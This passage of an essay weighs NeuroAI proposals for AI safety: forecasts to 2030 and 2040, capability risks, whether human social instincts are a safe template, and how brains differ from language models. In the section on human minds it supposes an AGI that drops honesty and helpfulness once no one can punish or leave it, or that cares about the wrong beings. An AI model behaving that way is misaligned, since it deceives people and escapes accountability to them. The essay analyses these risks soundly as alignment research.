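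| Proposal | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability methods | Better versions of tools already in use | The same, for newer kinds of model |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Tests on existing recordings and a few hundred new hours | Large datasets made for the purpose |
| Sensory digital twins | Tests of whether twins of early visual areas resist attacks | Twins of later visual areas |
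| Cognitive architectures | Readable models of behaviour in simple tasks | Possibly a complete system |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Small trials with simulated agents | A full curriculum, if the trials work |
| Loss and reward functions | Experiments on drives in artificial agents | Maps of reward circuits in several mammals |
| Embodied digital twins | Better models of movement | Possibly simulated animals that choose what to do |
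| Detailed brain models | Models of flies, perhaps a mouse connectome | Perhaps a mouse emulation, with a human one much less likely |

The proponents' answer about faster tools is much stronger on Erdil's timeline. At the current doubling time of 5.2 years, the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once would grow 1.7-fold by the end of 2030. At the roadmap's hoped-for doubling time of two years, it would grow fourfold. By the end of 2040, it would grow about 6-fold at the current rate and 128-fold at the faster one. Extra money for recording technology would therefore make little difference by 2030, but about a 20-fold difference by 2040.

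Advanced AI could also speed up neuroscience, as it already has by proofreading brain maps. But much of the time in these projects is spent on surgery, slicing tissue and waiting for animals to grow up, which better software can't shorten by much. According to a caption in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), The Transmitter's interview with the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo, AI is expected to help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI" in the long term. If Patel's dates are right, those long-term findings may come too late to help with AI safety.

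Some neuroscientists are sceptical of these forecasts. Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the study that tested neuroscience methods on a microprocessor, has argued with Ioana Marinescu that the economic benefits of more intelligence may level off. Byrnes debated this with Kording at length online and doesn't seem to have changed Kording's mind. If Kording is right, the research is less urgently needed, so its slow pace matters less.

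The brain's relevance to AI safety also depends on how much time is left before AGI. Byrnes's more diplomatic argument for working on brain-like AGI is that nobody knows which kind of algorithm will produce AGI, and that far fewer safety researchers are preparing for a brain-like one than for language models. Byrnes also guesses that language models will plateau before AGI, and joked in late 2025 that this would happen any day now, but it hadn't happened a year later.

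If language models reach AGI by 2030, most brain research will come too late and address the wrong kind of system. If language models stall, neuroscientists will have more time, and AI developers will have more reason to look to the brain for the next design. The roadmap's larger projects therefore make sense mainly as insurance against the second case. That could justify spending some safety money on them, but someone who shares Patel's view should spend very little.

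### Would it speed up capabilities?

Byrnes expects that once someone understands the cortex's learning algorithm, people will easily get impressive and profitable results from it, as long as it is weak enough to control. Research that reveals the algorithm could therefore bring dangerous AI closer. Mineault and colleagues address this concern by favoring projects that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, and they acknowledge that some ways of studying and copying neural systems could increase risks.

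In a talk at the Devcon conference two weeks before the roadmap's release, Mineault made a more positive case, linking NeuroAI to "d/acc", the idea of speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. Robust vision is a reasonable example because it mostly helps the people who run a system against those trying to fool it, though it also makes military drones harder to fool and therefore better weapons.

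The larger problem is that a preference stated in a roadmap doesn't bind anyone who uses the results. Zador co-wrote the roadmap and co-led *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which aims mainly to overcome the limitations of current AI. Brain data can also improve AI capabilities directly. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety* cites a 2026 study in which EEG signals improved a transformer's performance by changing which parts of the input it attended to.

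Companies have an incentive to adopt anything that makes their models more capable, but Byrnes doubts that profit-seeking companies will ever face immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research. If he is right, companies would probably use a discovery that could serve either purpose to improve capabilities first.

However, this objection is hard to reconcile with the one about speed. If neuroscience is too slow to make AI much safer by 2030, it is probably also too slow to make AI much more powerful by then. The capability risk matters mostly in the longer scenario, where brain research has time to influence AI. Byrnes's preference for studying the brain's drives first would also matter most in that scenario.

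### Are human minds a safe model?

The yearly surveys sort agendas partly by a list of hard alignment problems from the researcher David Dalrymple. One problem on the list is that human-like minds and goals "are not necessarily safe". The 2024 survey suggests that Byrnes's agenda could help with a different problem, which is that human values are fragile and hard to specify.

Mineault and colleagues themselves point out that even choosing Gandhi as a template would raise difficult questions about values and identity. A copy of an admirable person might also turn out differently from the original, as identical twins often lead different lives. They therefore propose copying only selected traits.

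In The Transmitter, Mineault concedes that scientists poorly understand many of the relevant traits, including how people balance competing rewards and how they simulate other minds well enough to cooperate. This is a major concession, because copying only selected traits depends on understanding them.

Byrnes's biggest doubt about copying human social instincts into AGI at all is that they may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody is far more powerful than everyone else. Those conditions might have to hold for as long as the AGI runs, and Byrnes is concerned that this isn't feasible.

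*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a possible failure in which traits such as honesty and helpfulness don't survive in an AGI that nobody can punish or leave. A shopkeeper, for example, may be honest partly out of habit and partly because cheated customers can complain or go elsewhere. If the habit depends on the customers' power, a similar habit in an AGI might not last without that pressure. Another possible failure is that the AGI has the wrong "moral circle", meaning the set of beings it cares about.

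Byrnes also gives the best reply, which is that if humans can build a system that leads to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too, and if humans can't, the situation is hopeless anyway. *Two paths forward* bases trust in this kind of AGI on knowing the process that formed its goals, without anyone having to choose the goals directly. But that trust is justified only if both the AGI's instincts and its circumstances are human-like.

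### Are brains and language models too different?

One objection to applying neuroscience to language models is that the models may lack mechanisms corresponding to the ones neuroscientists study. On Byrnes's account, the brain's innate circuits keep training the rest of the brain throughout life, whereas a typical language model stops learning before its release. This objection is stronger than the point that brains and language models are made of different parts, because two systems can do the same job in different ways.

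If neuroscientists found the exact circuit that makes people feel bad about hurting someone, developers could try to turn it into a reward for reinforcement learning. But that reward would be applied to a system that had already formed its concepts from text, and the system would stop learning from it once training ended.

Byrnes largely agrees that the lessons apply to a different kind of AI. *My AGI safety research* likens brain-like AGI more to the systems that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than to the language models of the 2020s. Byrnes imagines that developers of brain-like AGI will need to write a reward function without knowing what to put in it, and hopes they will find good answers in the published research.

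The recent history of AI also supports the objection. When Zador and colleagues called for NeuroAI in 2022, some people in the safety community replied that ideas from neuroscience were becoming less important to AI, while scaling up simple systems kept exceeding sceptics' expectations. Both trends have continued since then.

One reply is that artificial networks resemble brains more than their components suggest. A commenter on *What's the problem & Why work on it now*, the first essay in Byrnes's series, argued that safety researchers should take NeuroAI seriously because researchers since 2014 had found very deep correspondences between AI programs and certain brain regions. This evidence looks weaker now, because networks trained for very different purposes often predict brain activity about equally well.

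Proponents' better reply is that several of the proposals don't need brains and models to be alike. An engineer can use a neuroscientist's method to test whether a component of any network matters. And if vision models already worked like the visual cortex, there would be no robustness left to copy from it.

The value of brain data depends on how much models' concepts differ from people's. According to Arb Research, the most common approach to safety, adjusting a model's behaviour through further training, rests partly on the assumption that models already learn roughly human concepts. If they do, brain data have less to add, but if their concepts are completely unlike people's, models may not be able to use the data. Brain-tuned speech models improved at several language tasks, so there seems to be a useful middle ground for language, but nobody has yet shown that one exists for an AI system's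 goals.
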